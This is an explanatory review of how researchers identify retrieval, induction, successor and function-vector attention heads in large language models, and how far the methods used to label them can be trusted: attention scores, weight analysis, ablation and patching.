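# Retrieval, successor and function-vector heads in large language models: how they are identified and how well the labels hold

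## Attention heads and the evidence used to name their function

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that run in parallel and carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Llama 2 7B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, have named some heads for what they seem to do. Retrieval heads copy facts out of long documents. Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

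Training sets a model's weights without assigning functions to its attention heads, so researchers have to measure what a head does after training. A label like "retrieval head" is therefore only as reliable as the measurement used to assign it, and the measurements in use differ enough that a head can score high on one and low on another.

### What a head reads and writes

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. The model keeps one running vector for each token position, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the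 vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads write into the stream, and so does the MLP, a feed-forward block in each layer that works on one position at a time. For the last token of a prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

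$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer below, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$.

Researchers can study one attention head alone because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together. Textbook descriptions of attention obscure this sum by stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. A researcher can therefore record, subtract or replace the vector that one head contributes without changing any other term in the layer. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix also shows, apart from a rescaling step, which logits the head raises directly. The full effects of changing one head do not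 add up as neatly, because later layers take the altered sum as input and their MLPs respond to it nonlinearly.

Within a head there is a second separation. The head first has to settle where to attend. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including the current one, compares the query with every key, and turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. It then has to settle what to write. It computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by its output matrix. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

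$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query and key weights affect only the attention pattern $A$. Elhage and colleagues call them the QK circuit, and call the value and output weights $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit. For a given amount of attention on a token, what the head writes from that token depends only on the vector there.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" points out that, because of this division of labour, a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". When the head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", its OV circuit promotes the same words whichever preposition it started from.

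### Induction heads

The first well-understood label, "induction head", came from the same work on toy models. In transformers with two layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. This pattern is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B].

The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it, so that the position holding B also contains information about A. When A appears again, the query of the induction head in the later layer matches this information, and the head attends to B and copies it. A head in a one-layer model cannot do this, because no earlier layer has added the information about A to B's position.

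Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, show the effect on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. As induction heads form during training, the model gets much better at the last token of "The Dursleys", which the passage repeats. It gets worse at the first "Mrs Potter", since both earlier cases of "Mrs" led to "Dursley". (The authors went on to argue that induction heads drive most in-context learning, a larger claim which later work disputes.)

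"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two behaviors, both tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, where the head attends back to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second is copying, where the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to an earlier word merely because that word is likely to come next, which could be mistaken for induction. Random tokens avoid this problem because only the repetition helps predict the next token.

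The score in common use covers the first part. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, repeat them once as $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that goes to the right place:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

The term inside the sum is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy. If "harbour" and "oxide" are tokens 7 and 8, the score counts the head's attention from the second "harbour" to the first "oxide". Yin and Steinhardt divide by the total attention, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and average over 1,000 random sequences. Olsson and colleagues had used a shorter sequence, 25 tokens repeated four times, and averaged over 10 examples.

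This formula does not test whether the head copies anything. The omission matters little for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately and found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score too, most clearly at the top of the range. That correlation is an empirical finding about induction heads and may not hold for other kinds of head.

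Researchers at Redwood Research, whose replication appears alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, tested the description itself in two-layer models. They replaced a head's real attention with an idealized rule and measured how much of the head's effect on performance the rule preserved. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back preserved 99% of the effect. For the induction head, a simple version of the [A][B] … [A] rule preserved about 65%, and a version that also matched two preceding tokens preserved a further 10%. The description therefore missed about a quarter of the effect of even the best-understood head in a toy model.

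Researchers identify other named heads in much the same way. They pick a behaviour, build inputs that isolate it, score every head and name the ones with the highest scores. The scores form a continuum, as Olsson and colleagues concede, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, count the top 2% of heads as induction heads.

### Three kinds of evidence, and how each can mislead

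An invented example helps compare the methods for finding out what a head does. A prompt contains the sentence "Mara keeps the spare key in the blue tin", continues with several pages about gardening, and ends with "Mara keeps the spare key in the". The model gives "blue" an 80% probability of being the next word. The question is which heads retrieved "blue" from the earlier sentence.

Looking at where each head attends takes the least compute, since one run of the model gives every attention weight. But ranking heads by attention can place a head with little effect on the output above one with a larger effect. Suppose one head puts 90% of its attention on "blue", but its OV circuit would add only 0.1 to the logit of "blue" at full attention, so it contributes 0.09. Another head puts 20% of its attention there and would add 5 at full attention, so it contributes 1.0.

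Heads sometimes attend to tokens without moving much information from them. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head that finds no match often rests its attention on some token whose value vector is small. They recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector to show how much the head moves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw this resting behaviour in retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. When a model failed to find the requested sentence and made up an answer, those heads mostly attended to the first token of the text.

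Researchers questioned whether attention explains a model's predictions before any of these labels existed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most-attended tokens often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to a person, from faithfulness, whether it describes what the model really uses. An attention map that highlights "blue" is highly plausible, but we don't know whether it is faithful until someone intervenes on the head.

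A second approach analyzes a head's weights without running prompts, so the result has the advantage of not depending on the choice of test sentences. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix gives a table with a column for every possible input token and a row for every possible output token. The column for "blue" lists how much the head would raise or lower each output token's logit if it attended only to "blue". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look for patterns or compute a summary.

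The weights show what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it ever does. For example, a head whose column for "blue" adds 6 to the logit of "blue" is a textbook copier. But if it puts 99% of its attention on the first token of the prompt about Mara's key and 1% on "blue", it adds only 0.06 to that logit. In deeper models, earlier layers have also added to the original embedding by the time a head reads the stream at "blue", and a table built from raw embeddings leaves out those additions.

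Elhage and colleagues tested for copying by summarizing the table with its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying. They warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. The statistic therefore shows only that a head copies on average, which is a weaker claim than the label "copying" may suggest.

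The remaining approach is to change the head's output while the model runs and see how the answer changes. Ablation removes the head's contribution. Zero ablation sets the output vector to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation because the later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training. Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation and distinguished two versions. A full ablation lets the removal affect every later computation. A pattern-preserving ablation first records where all the heads attend in a normal run and then keeps those attention patterns fixed, so that the removal affects what later heads copy but not where they attend.

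Activation patching replaces an output with one taken from other runs of the model. In the most important experiment for function-vector heads, Todd and colleagues took a head's average output on prompts whose examples correctly demonstrate a task, inserted it while the model processed a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Patching tests whether a head's output can push the model towards an answer it would otherwise miss, while ablation tests whether the model relies on the head for a given input.

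Interventions give causal evidence, which the other two approaches cannot, but they too can mislead. Suppose a head retrieves "blue" and adds 4 to its logit, and the model gives "blue" a probability of 80%. If nothing else changed, removing the head would cut that probability to about 7%. But a head in a later layer copies "blue" whenever the word is not already well ahead of the alternatives, so the measured probability after the removal is 78%. The experimenter then wrongly concludes that the first head does not retrieve "blue".

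Ablation can just as easily make a head seem to carry information that it doesn't. Suppose another head writes nearly the same vector whatever the text, and a later MLP works properly only when that vector is present. Zeroing the head lowers the probability of "blue" to 35%, although the head carries no information about keys or tins. Mean ablation would barely change the answer, because the head's average output is close to what it always writes. Olsson and colleagues describe both hazards in a footnote, noting that an ablation can "break" neurons in an MLP by shifting their input, and that a mechanism that normally uses two heads may still work with one.

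Patching can also produce false positives. A head's output recorded on a sentence about a blue car might also make the model more likely to answer "blue" in the prompt about the key, but this would be weak evidence that the head can find anything in a document.

### Which evidence came first for each label

The three head types differ in which of these approaches originally defined them. Wu and colleagues defined retrieval heads by attention. They count how often the token a head attends to most is the token the model is producing, while the model repeats a sentence hidden in a long text. This score measures only how often attention and output match, so they removed the heads afterwards as a check.

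In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) define successor heads by their weights. They feed tokens such as "Monday" through the embedding, the first MLP and a head's OV circuit, and look for heads whose output favours "Tuesday" over the other days. The test uses no prompt, so a head can pass it without ever attending to a weekday in real text.

The label "function-vector head" is based on patching experiments. Todd and colleagues selected the heads whose average outputs, when patched into prompts with shuffled labels, did most to restore the correct answers. This method identifies heads by their effect on the model's output, but it doesn't show where they attend or what their weights would write for a given token.

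## Finding retrieval heads by what they copy

The label "retrieval head" comes from a copying test. Greg Kamradt's 2023 needle-in-a-haystack test hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and gives the model a question that only the needle answers. Wu and colleagues ran it on openly available models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5) and recorded where every head attended while the model wrote its answer. One of their needles recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park, on a sunny day, as the best way to enjoy San Francisco.

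The needle must contain information the model doesn't already know. Otherwise the model could answer correctly without reading it, and a head's attention to the needle would be weak evidence of retrieval. Wu and colleagues chose needles unrelated to the surrounding text and checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions from memory. Bayram (2026) used a stricter method in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hiding a "secret passphrase" of five random letters and digits that the model could not have learned in training or reasonably guessed.

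### Scoring a head token by token

The model generates its answer one token at a time, always taking the most probable one. At each step, Wu and colleagues find the input position to which a given head attends most. They credit the head if that position lies inside the needle and the token there is the same as the token being generated. Write $w$ for the generated token, $x_j$ for the input token at position $j$, $a$ for the head's attention weights and $i_q$ for the positions that the needle occupies. The conditions are then

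$$j = \arg\max(a), \qquad j \in i_q, \qquad x_j = w$$

If $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens for which head $h$ received credit, the head's retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

The sentence "Mara keeps the spare key in the blue tin." makes a needle of ten tokens if every word and the full stop count as one each. Suppose someone asks the model where Mara keeps the spare key and it repeats the whole sentence. An invented head might behave like this:

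| Token generated | Where the head attends most | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | first token of the document | no |
| keeps | "keeps" in the needle | yes |
| the | "the" in a passage about roses | no |
| spare | "spare" in the needle | yes |
| key | "key" in the needle | yes |
| in | "in" in the needle | yes |
| the | "the" in the needle | yes |
| blue | "blue" in the needle | yes |
| tin | "blue" in the needle | no |
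| . | "." in the needle | yes |

The head gets credit for seven of the ten tokens, so its score on this run is 0.7. At the third step it attended to the right word outside the needle, and at the ninth it attended to the wrong word in the needle.

Only the position with the most attention counts, regardless of the amount. The head could receive credit for "blue" with 20% of its attention there, as long as no other position had more. At the first step, it could have put 44% on "Mara" and still received no credit if 45% went to the opening token.

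The denominator is the full length of the needle, so a short answer also limits how high a head can score. If the model replies only "in the blue tin", it generates four of the ten needle tokens, and no head can score above 0.4. Scores are therefore easiest to compare when the models repeat the needle in full.

An induction head could also do well on this test. Just before the model generates "blue", the last token in the text is "the", and the head has to attend from there to the word that followed the same phrase earlier, which is the [A][B] … [A] → [B] pattern. Wu and colleagues argue that they did more than rediscover induction heads, but most of the differences they list are in how the studies were done. They used larger models and asked questions without giving worked examples. They did not test whether the heads with high retrieval scores also continue repeated random tokens.

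### From one run to a label

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 runs, because a single run is weak evidence about a head. They used three sets, each with its own question, needle and haystack. For each set, they tested 20 document lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and at each length they inserted the needle at 10 depths, from the start of the document to the end. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1.

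The design varies length and depth thoroughly but uses only three needles, so the heads it identifies may be specific to those sentences. In a separate check on Mistral 7B, increasing the number of needles from 10 to 100 did not change which heads the procedure found. The rankings in Llama 2 also stabilized after fluctuating early on.

Finding only the strongest heads may not require most of the 600 runs. The notes for the code, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), recommend stopping at 5,000 tokens if time or hardware is short. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, followed this advice when they looked for retrieval heads in newer models. The notes also explain that FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention, does not return the attention weights, so the program uses it to read the document and switches to ordinary attention while the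 model generates the answer.

Retrieval scores also depend on whether runs with wrong answers are counted. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, drop any run in which the output contains half or fewer of the words in the correct answer, a filter they attribute to Wu and colleagues. The score therefore describes what heads do when retrieval works. If failed runs were included, frequent failures alone would reduce the number of heads above the threshold.

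The threshold of 0.1 is low. Wu and colleagues describe it in one place as copying in at least 10% of the tests and in another as retrieving at least 10% of the needle's tokens. These descriptions can fit quite different heads. A head that copies the whole needle in one run out of ten averages 0.1, and so does a head that copies one token in ten in every run. The same threshold also doesn't suit every model. Ma and Okazaki kept 0.1 for Llama 3.1 but chose 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3 after pilot experiments.

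### How many heads pass

Most heads rarely or never copy from the needle in this sense. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero and another 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1. About 3% to 6% passed the threshold, which would be roughly 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024.

Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that less than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, and readers often see the finding stated that way. But the paper has given similar percentages for different score thresholds. In the 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues reported in a figure caption that less than 5% of heads scored above 0.5, but in the main text they put the share above 0.1 at about 5%. The version published at ICLR in 2025 gives 3% to 6% for the lower threshold and 0.1% to 0.8% for the higher one. The abstract's wording did not change, although some models evidently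 exceed 5% at the lower threshold.

The published caption still contains an inconsistency. It says that "(2.6 + 0.6)%" of the heads in Llama 2 7B 80K, which is Llama 2 7B with further training on long texts, retrieve more than half the time, but also that fewer than 1% of heads in any model score above 0.5. The scores in the ecosyste.ms copy of the code notes suggest an explanation. The model's best head, head 19 in layer 16, averages 0.94, and the next two average 0.92 and 0.80. Only six of its 1,024 heads, or 0.6%, are above 0.5. The other 2.6% are then probably the heads between 0.1 and 0.5, which would give this model about 33 retrieval heads in total.

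A claim that "5% of heads do retrieval" therefore depends on the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.1, where the scores have no obvious gap. The more robust result is that a handful of heads in each model attend to the right token most of the time, while most heads almost never do.

### Masking the heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models need the highest-scoring heads by masking them and repeating the needle test with needles they had not used to find the heads. This was a good precaution, because heads selected for their attention to three sentences might have mattered only for those sentences. A drop in performance on new needles is much harder to explain that way.

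Masking the top 20 heads in Llama 2 7B 80K reduced its needle score to 63.6, while masking 20 random heads left it at 94.7. This model, Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 6B 200K all scored below 50 with their top 50 heads masked (about 5% of the total). Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores far less. However, if only about 33 heads in the Llama model pass the threshold, its top 50 include some that are not retrieval heads by the paper's definition.

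Bayram found a starker contrast. Masking 87 selected heads reduced accuracy on the random passphrases from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The same contrast appeared in a second model family. Bayram selected the heads with a simpler score, which checks whether a head attends most to the needle where the answer begins. Unlike the original score, it does not require the attended token to match the generated one. The experiment, reported in a preprint by a single researcher, therefore supports the general claim that models depend on a small group of heads that attend to the needle, but it is weaker support for the exact list of heads that the original score would give.

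How a head is masked affects what these experiments remove. The code notes describe masking either the head in the attention matrix or its query. If masking the query means setting it to zero, the head attends equally to every position, so it can no longer fetch a particular word but still writes an average of the values. Ma and Okazaki instead set the head's part of the output matrix to zero, which removes its entire contribution.

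Wu and colleagues also say that masking affects factual accuracy and leaves fluency intact. Their main example fits this, since the masked model recommends going to the beach, which is fluent but has nothing to do with the sandwich. Some examples in their appendix fit less well. Asked about an invented desert whose sands glow at night, a model with 100 retrieval heads masked produced a barely coherent sentence about gnomes and a cavern. With 100 random heads masked instead, it correctly mentioned the glowing sands and the heat they hold. Masking that many high-scoring heads seems to harm more than the model's ability to look up a fact.

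### Documents and step-by-step reasoning

Needle tests are artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tried the masking on more ordinary tasks with Mistral 7B Instruct. For document questions, they had GPT-4 write questions and answers about paragraphs from recent news articles, which Mistral could not have memorized. They scored Mistral's answers with F1, which measures overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

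They report that masking 50 and 100 retrieval heads reduced F1 by 9.2% and 23.1%. The values printed in their chart suggest that these figures are differences in F1 points from the random-masking control. With 50 heads masked, F1 appears to be 47.5 for retrieval heads and 56.7 for random ones, and with 100 it appears to be 32.3 and 55.4. The intact model scored 55.7. On this reading, random masking barely changed F1, while masking 100 retrieval heads reduced it by about two-fifths, a larger effect than the reported 23.1%.

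Wu and colleagues also compared answering directly with reasoning in writing first, known as chain of thought. They expected retrieval heads to matter more for chain of thought, because a model that reasons in steps has to keep copying numbers and conditions from the question and its earlier steps. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

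The most useful contrast is on MMLU, between direct answers and chain of thought. Judging by the charts, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered accuracy on direct answers only from 57.0 to 54.0, and masking 100 random heads had nearly the same effect. With chain of thought, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 26.1, while masking 50 random heads lowered it to 37.6. The gap was smaller with 100 heads masked, when accuracy was 24.8 for retrieval heads and 29.3 for random heads. Masking any 100 heads would apparently have caused most of that loss.

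Masking 100 retrieval heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K with chain of thought from 45.1 to 2.0. Masking 100 random heads also did substantial damage, lowering it to 21.3. The direct-answer version of GSM8K isn't a useful comparison, because the intact model scored only about 2.5 and could hardly do worse. On MuSiQue, masking retrieval heads lowered the score by only about two points, even with chain of thought.

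In the failed answers, the model loses details of the question. In one problem, Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair, for a total of $243. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model changed the price of the pants to $22, left out the shoes and arrived at $125. It also calculated three times $16.50 as $59.10 instead of $49.50. It had copied that price correctly, so this is an arithmetic error rather than a retrieval error. The drop in GSM8K accuracy probably comes from both kinds of error. The random-head control can correct for general damage only if random heads are as important to arithmetic as the masked ones.

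### Three kinds of failed retrieval

Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on the needle test into three types. In an incomplete retrieval, the model gives only part of the needle, such as recommending Dolores Park on a sunny day without mentioning the sandwich. In a hallucination, it makes up an answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In a wrong extraction, it takes its answer from an irrelevant part of the haystack.

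Masking more heads first produced incomplete retrievals, typically once the masked heads included all those with scores above 0.4, a threshold that nine heads in Llama 2 7B 80K exceed. The weaker heads left in place could still supply fragments of the needle, which fits the finding that some heads copy almost any needle while others copy only certain phrases. With further masking, hallucinations became more common until the model failed to retrieve anything.

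Models also made mistakes when no heads were masked. During hallucinations, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the document's first token, but during wrong extractions they were active and attended to the wrong passage. Monitoring how active these heads are might therefore reveal a hallucination, but detecting a wrong extraction would require checking where they attend. Wu and colleagues illustrate these patterns with examples and do not report how often each type of mistake occurred.

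### What the score leaves out

The score counts only verbatim copying. Suppose a document mentions that Mara moved to Paris, and the model has to name the country she lives in. A head could do the required retrieval by attending to "Paris" and raising the logit of "France", but this wouldn't raise its score because the two tokens are different. Wu and colleagues note that the heads they found also matter for paraphrasing, and their masking examples support this. But those heads were selected for copying, so this evidence can't reveal heads that retrieve meaning and never copy. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve* (2025) proposes a different score based on the query.

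Gema and colleagues measured how much this matters with NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question shares little or no wording with the needle, so the model has to work out the connection. The highest average retrieval score for any head was 0.97 on ordinary needles and 0.03 on NoLiMa. By this measure, the models would seem to have almost no retrieval heads on NoLiMa, even though they can often do the task.

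They also object that the score ignores what a head writes. Their alternative, Logit-Contribution Scoring, takes both the attention pattern and the OV circuit into account. For each input position $j$, it computes how far the head raises the logit of the correct answer token $y$ directly:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention on position $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector there, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. The head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle minus the average sum over a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the document. A head that promotes the answer whatever text it attends to therefore gets a score near zero.

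Gema and colleagues work out that the older score agrees with the newer one if the head writes the token it attends to, different tokens have nearly unrelated unembedding vectors, and attention is concentrated on one position. Ordinary needle tests come close to meeting these conditions for a head that copies, but the first condition fails on NoLiMa.

To see which ranking finds the heads that matter, they ablated the top 50 heads under each and tested the model on 800 new NoLiMa questions. They ablated a head by replacing its query with a fixed average, so that its attention no longer responded to the text. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the correct one. The results below are for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.401 with no heads ablated.

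| Ranking used to pick the 50 heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| Retrieval score on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

When the researchers ablated random heads, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many they ablated. The heads that copy ordinary needles therefore contribute somewhat to the model's performance on NoLiMa, but the model evidently relies more on other heads.

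The third row helps separate the faults of the retrieval score. Its ranking also uses attention alone, but it counts all the attention on the needle and does not require a matching token. Those changes account for more than half of the difference between 0.337 and zero, and including what the head writes accounts for the rest in this model. Including what the head writes helped less consistently in other models. It made little difference in Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and in Gemma 3 27B, ablating 20 heads did more damage when they were chosen by attention alone.

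The winning method may be circular, since it selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing such heads lowers that logit almost by definition. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated heads that raise the answer's logit mainly from text outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal, which suggests that reading from the needle is what matters.

The older score still identifies heads that matter for realistic tasks. In three of the six models, ablating its top 50 heads reduced MuSiQue performance more than ablating the top 50 from Logit-Contribution Scoring. Questions that combine several facts probably require both literal copying and interpretation, so neither list includes all the heads needed.

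Two detection methods can identify mostly different retrieval heads in the same model. Bayram compared the simplified attention score with a stricter one based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. For Qwen2.5 7B, only 22% of the heads on either list were on both, which is about the overlap between two lists of 50 heads that share 18. For OLMo-2 7B, the figure was 47%.

The claim that models use these heads to retrieve rests on masking experiments, which test heads in groups. If performance collapses when 20 or 50 heads are masked at once, some of them must matter, but a few may cause nearly all of the drop. Gema and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method. Of the ten heads it ranked highest, only two in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B were also in the top ten when they measured the effect of patching heads one at a time.

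## Finding successor heads from their weights

Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads measures only what a head would write, whereas the retrieval score measures only where a head attends. A head passes the test for a token if what it would write from that token favours the successor over every other item in the sequence.

The calculation follows one short path through the model, from the embedding matrix $W_E$ through the first MLP and the head's OV matrix $W_{OV}$ (the product $W_O W_V$) to the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

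$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The resulting table is like the one Elhage and colleagues used to look for copying heads, except that it includes the first MLP.

For the token "Monday", an invented head might give the seven days these logits:

| Output token | Logit from the head |
|---|---|
| Monday | 2.1 |
| Tuesday | 7.4 |
| Wednesday | 6.0 |
| Thursday | 5.2 |
| Friday | 4.9 |
| Saturday | 3.8 |
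| Sunday | 3.1 |

"Tuesday" has the highest logit of the seven days, so the head passes the test for "Monday". It would still pass if the same column gave "morning" a logit of 9.0, because the test compares only the days.

Gould and colleagues checked whether the first MLP already computes the successor, which would leave the head only to pass it on. They tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with 1.4 billion parameters, using the Tuned Lens, a method that estimates what a model would predict from the vector at an intermediate layer. Just after the first MLP, the estimate was the correct successor less than 1% of the time. Instead, it usually completed a common phrase, such as "Sunday morning" or "first time". The increment therefore has to happen later, and the head is the only later component in the calculation.

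### Scoring a head on eight sequences

Gould and colleagues run the test on eight sets of tokens:

| Set | Items |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 1 to 200 |
| Number words | one to twenty |
| Ordinal words | first to tenth |
| Days | Monday to Sunday |
| Short days | Mon to Sun |
| Months | January to December |
| Short months | Jan to Dec |
| Letters | A to Z |

They also include variants of these items, because a tokenizer often has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Days and months wrap around, so "Monday" counts as the successor of "Sunday". The last items of the other sets, such as "Z", have no successor.

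A head's successor score is the share of these tokens for which it passes, and a successor head is one that scores above one half. A head that ranked the items at random would score less than 3%, far below that threshold. It would have a 1 in 7 chance on each of the seven days and a 1 in 200 chance on each of the 200 numerals, so it would get about one item right in each set, or roughly 8 of the 294 items in the table.

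The total score may not show which sequences a head increments. Counting each item once, numerals make up 200 of the 294, so a head that incremented only numerals could pass. Spelling variants change these proportions, but the scores for each set are still more informative than the total. Gould and colleagues plot the set scores separately for the best heads in three models.

The choice of threshold matters less for successor heads than for retrieval heads, at least in Pythia-1.4B, the model studied most closely. Its head L12H0 (layer 12, head 0) scores eight times as high as the next head. Since no score can exceed 1, every other head must score 0.125 or less, and a much lower threshold would still have picked out the same head. Heads that pass the threshold appear in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model tested.

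### Position and kind of sequence

L12H0 applies the same matrix to weekdays, months and numerals. This would be easiest to explain if the vectors it reads stored an item's position separately from the kind of sequence it belongs to. If $m(t)$ is the output of the first MLP for token $t$, the vector for "February" would then be roughly "second" plus "month":

$$m(\text{February}) \approx v_2 + v_{\text{month}}$$

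To increment the token, the head would only have to change the first term.

Gould and colleagues tested this idea by training two linear maps, one to extract the position and one the kind of sequence. They required the two parts to add up to the original vector. If the idea is right, the position part of "February" plus the kind part of "Monday" should come close to the vector for "Tuesday". They trained a decoder to turn such sums back into tokens, and it gave the right token for all 500 pairs held out from training.

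The individual tokens in those pairs could still have appeared in other pairs during training. Roman numerals are a harder test because the maps' training data included none. Adding the position part of "VII" to the kind part of "one" gave "seven". Among the numerals up to XII, only I, V and X failed consistently. These are also letters, and the maps gave them their positions in the alphabet, 9th, 22nd and 24th. In what the researchers call informal trials, the maps also extracted 3 from "triangle" and 7 from "week".

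The separation looks less clean when the successor head takes the recombined vectors as input. Its output was right for 90% of the ordinary pairs but only 12.5% of those with Roman numerals. For the position of "II" combined with the kind of "Monday", the output should have favoured "Wednesday" but instead favoured "Third", which is the right position in the wrong sequence. The position part evidently also contains some information about the kind of sequence, which affects the head but not the decoder.

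### Features for the last digit

To find out how the model represents position, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors from the first MLP. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a larger dictionary, which here had 512. For each number, they removed one feature at a time from the rebuilt vector, applied the successor head, and recorded which removal most reduced the probability of the next number.

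Numbers that end in the same digit often had the same most important feature. For each last digit, the researchers took ten numbers, such as 3, 13, 23, ..., 93, and picked the feature that ranked first most often. On average, it ranked first for 58.5% of the group. They call the ten resulting directions mod-10 features, because a number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, and write them $f_0$ to $f_9$. The feature $f_2$ is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve". Applying the head to $f_2$ alone raises the logits of numbers that end in 3.

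At 58.5%, about four in ten numbers still had a different top feature. A sparse autoencoder can also produce features that reflect its own training more than the model, so the researchers looked for the same structure in other ways. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a number's last digit from its vector. The probe's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the matching features, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated directions in a space this large score close to 0. The researchers also examined the 16 neurons in the first MLP that mattered most for incrementing. Several fired in a repeating pattern as the numbers rose, most often with a period of ten.

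The probe was trained only on numerals between 0 and 500, yet it gave the right position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 other tokens. It failed on January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. Its accuracy was uneven, with ten of the twelve months correct but only four of the seven days. Gould and colleagues write in their main text that the 102 tokens come from the other seven sets. However, the list in their appendix includes Roman numerals and no letters, so the result is not evidence that the features transfer to the alphabet.

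The researchers also trained probes for every modulus from 2 to 25. The mod-10 probe transferred best to words, even though months and days don't come in tens. The mod-7 probe misclassified all seven days, and the mod-12 probe misclassified four of the twelve months. Months therefore seem to share a representation with decimal numerals. But all of these probes were trained on numerals, so they would have missed a cycle of seven that the model uses only for days. Such a cycle may well exist, since *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

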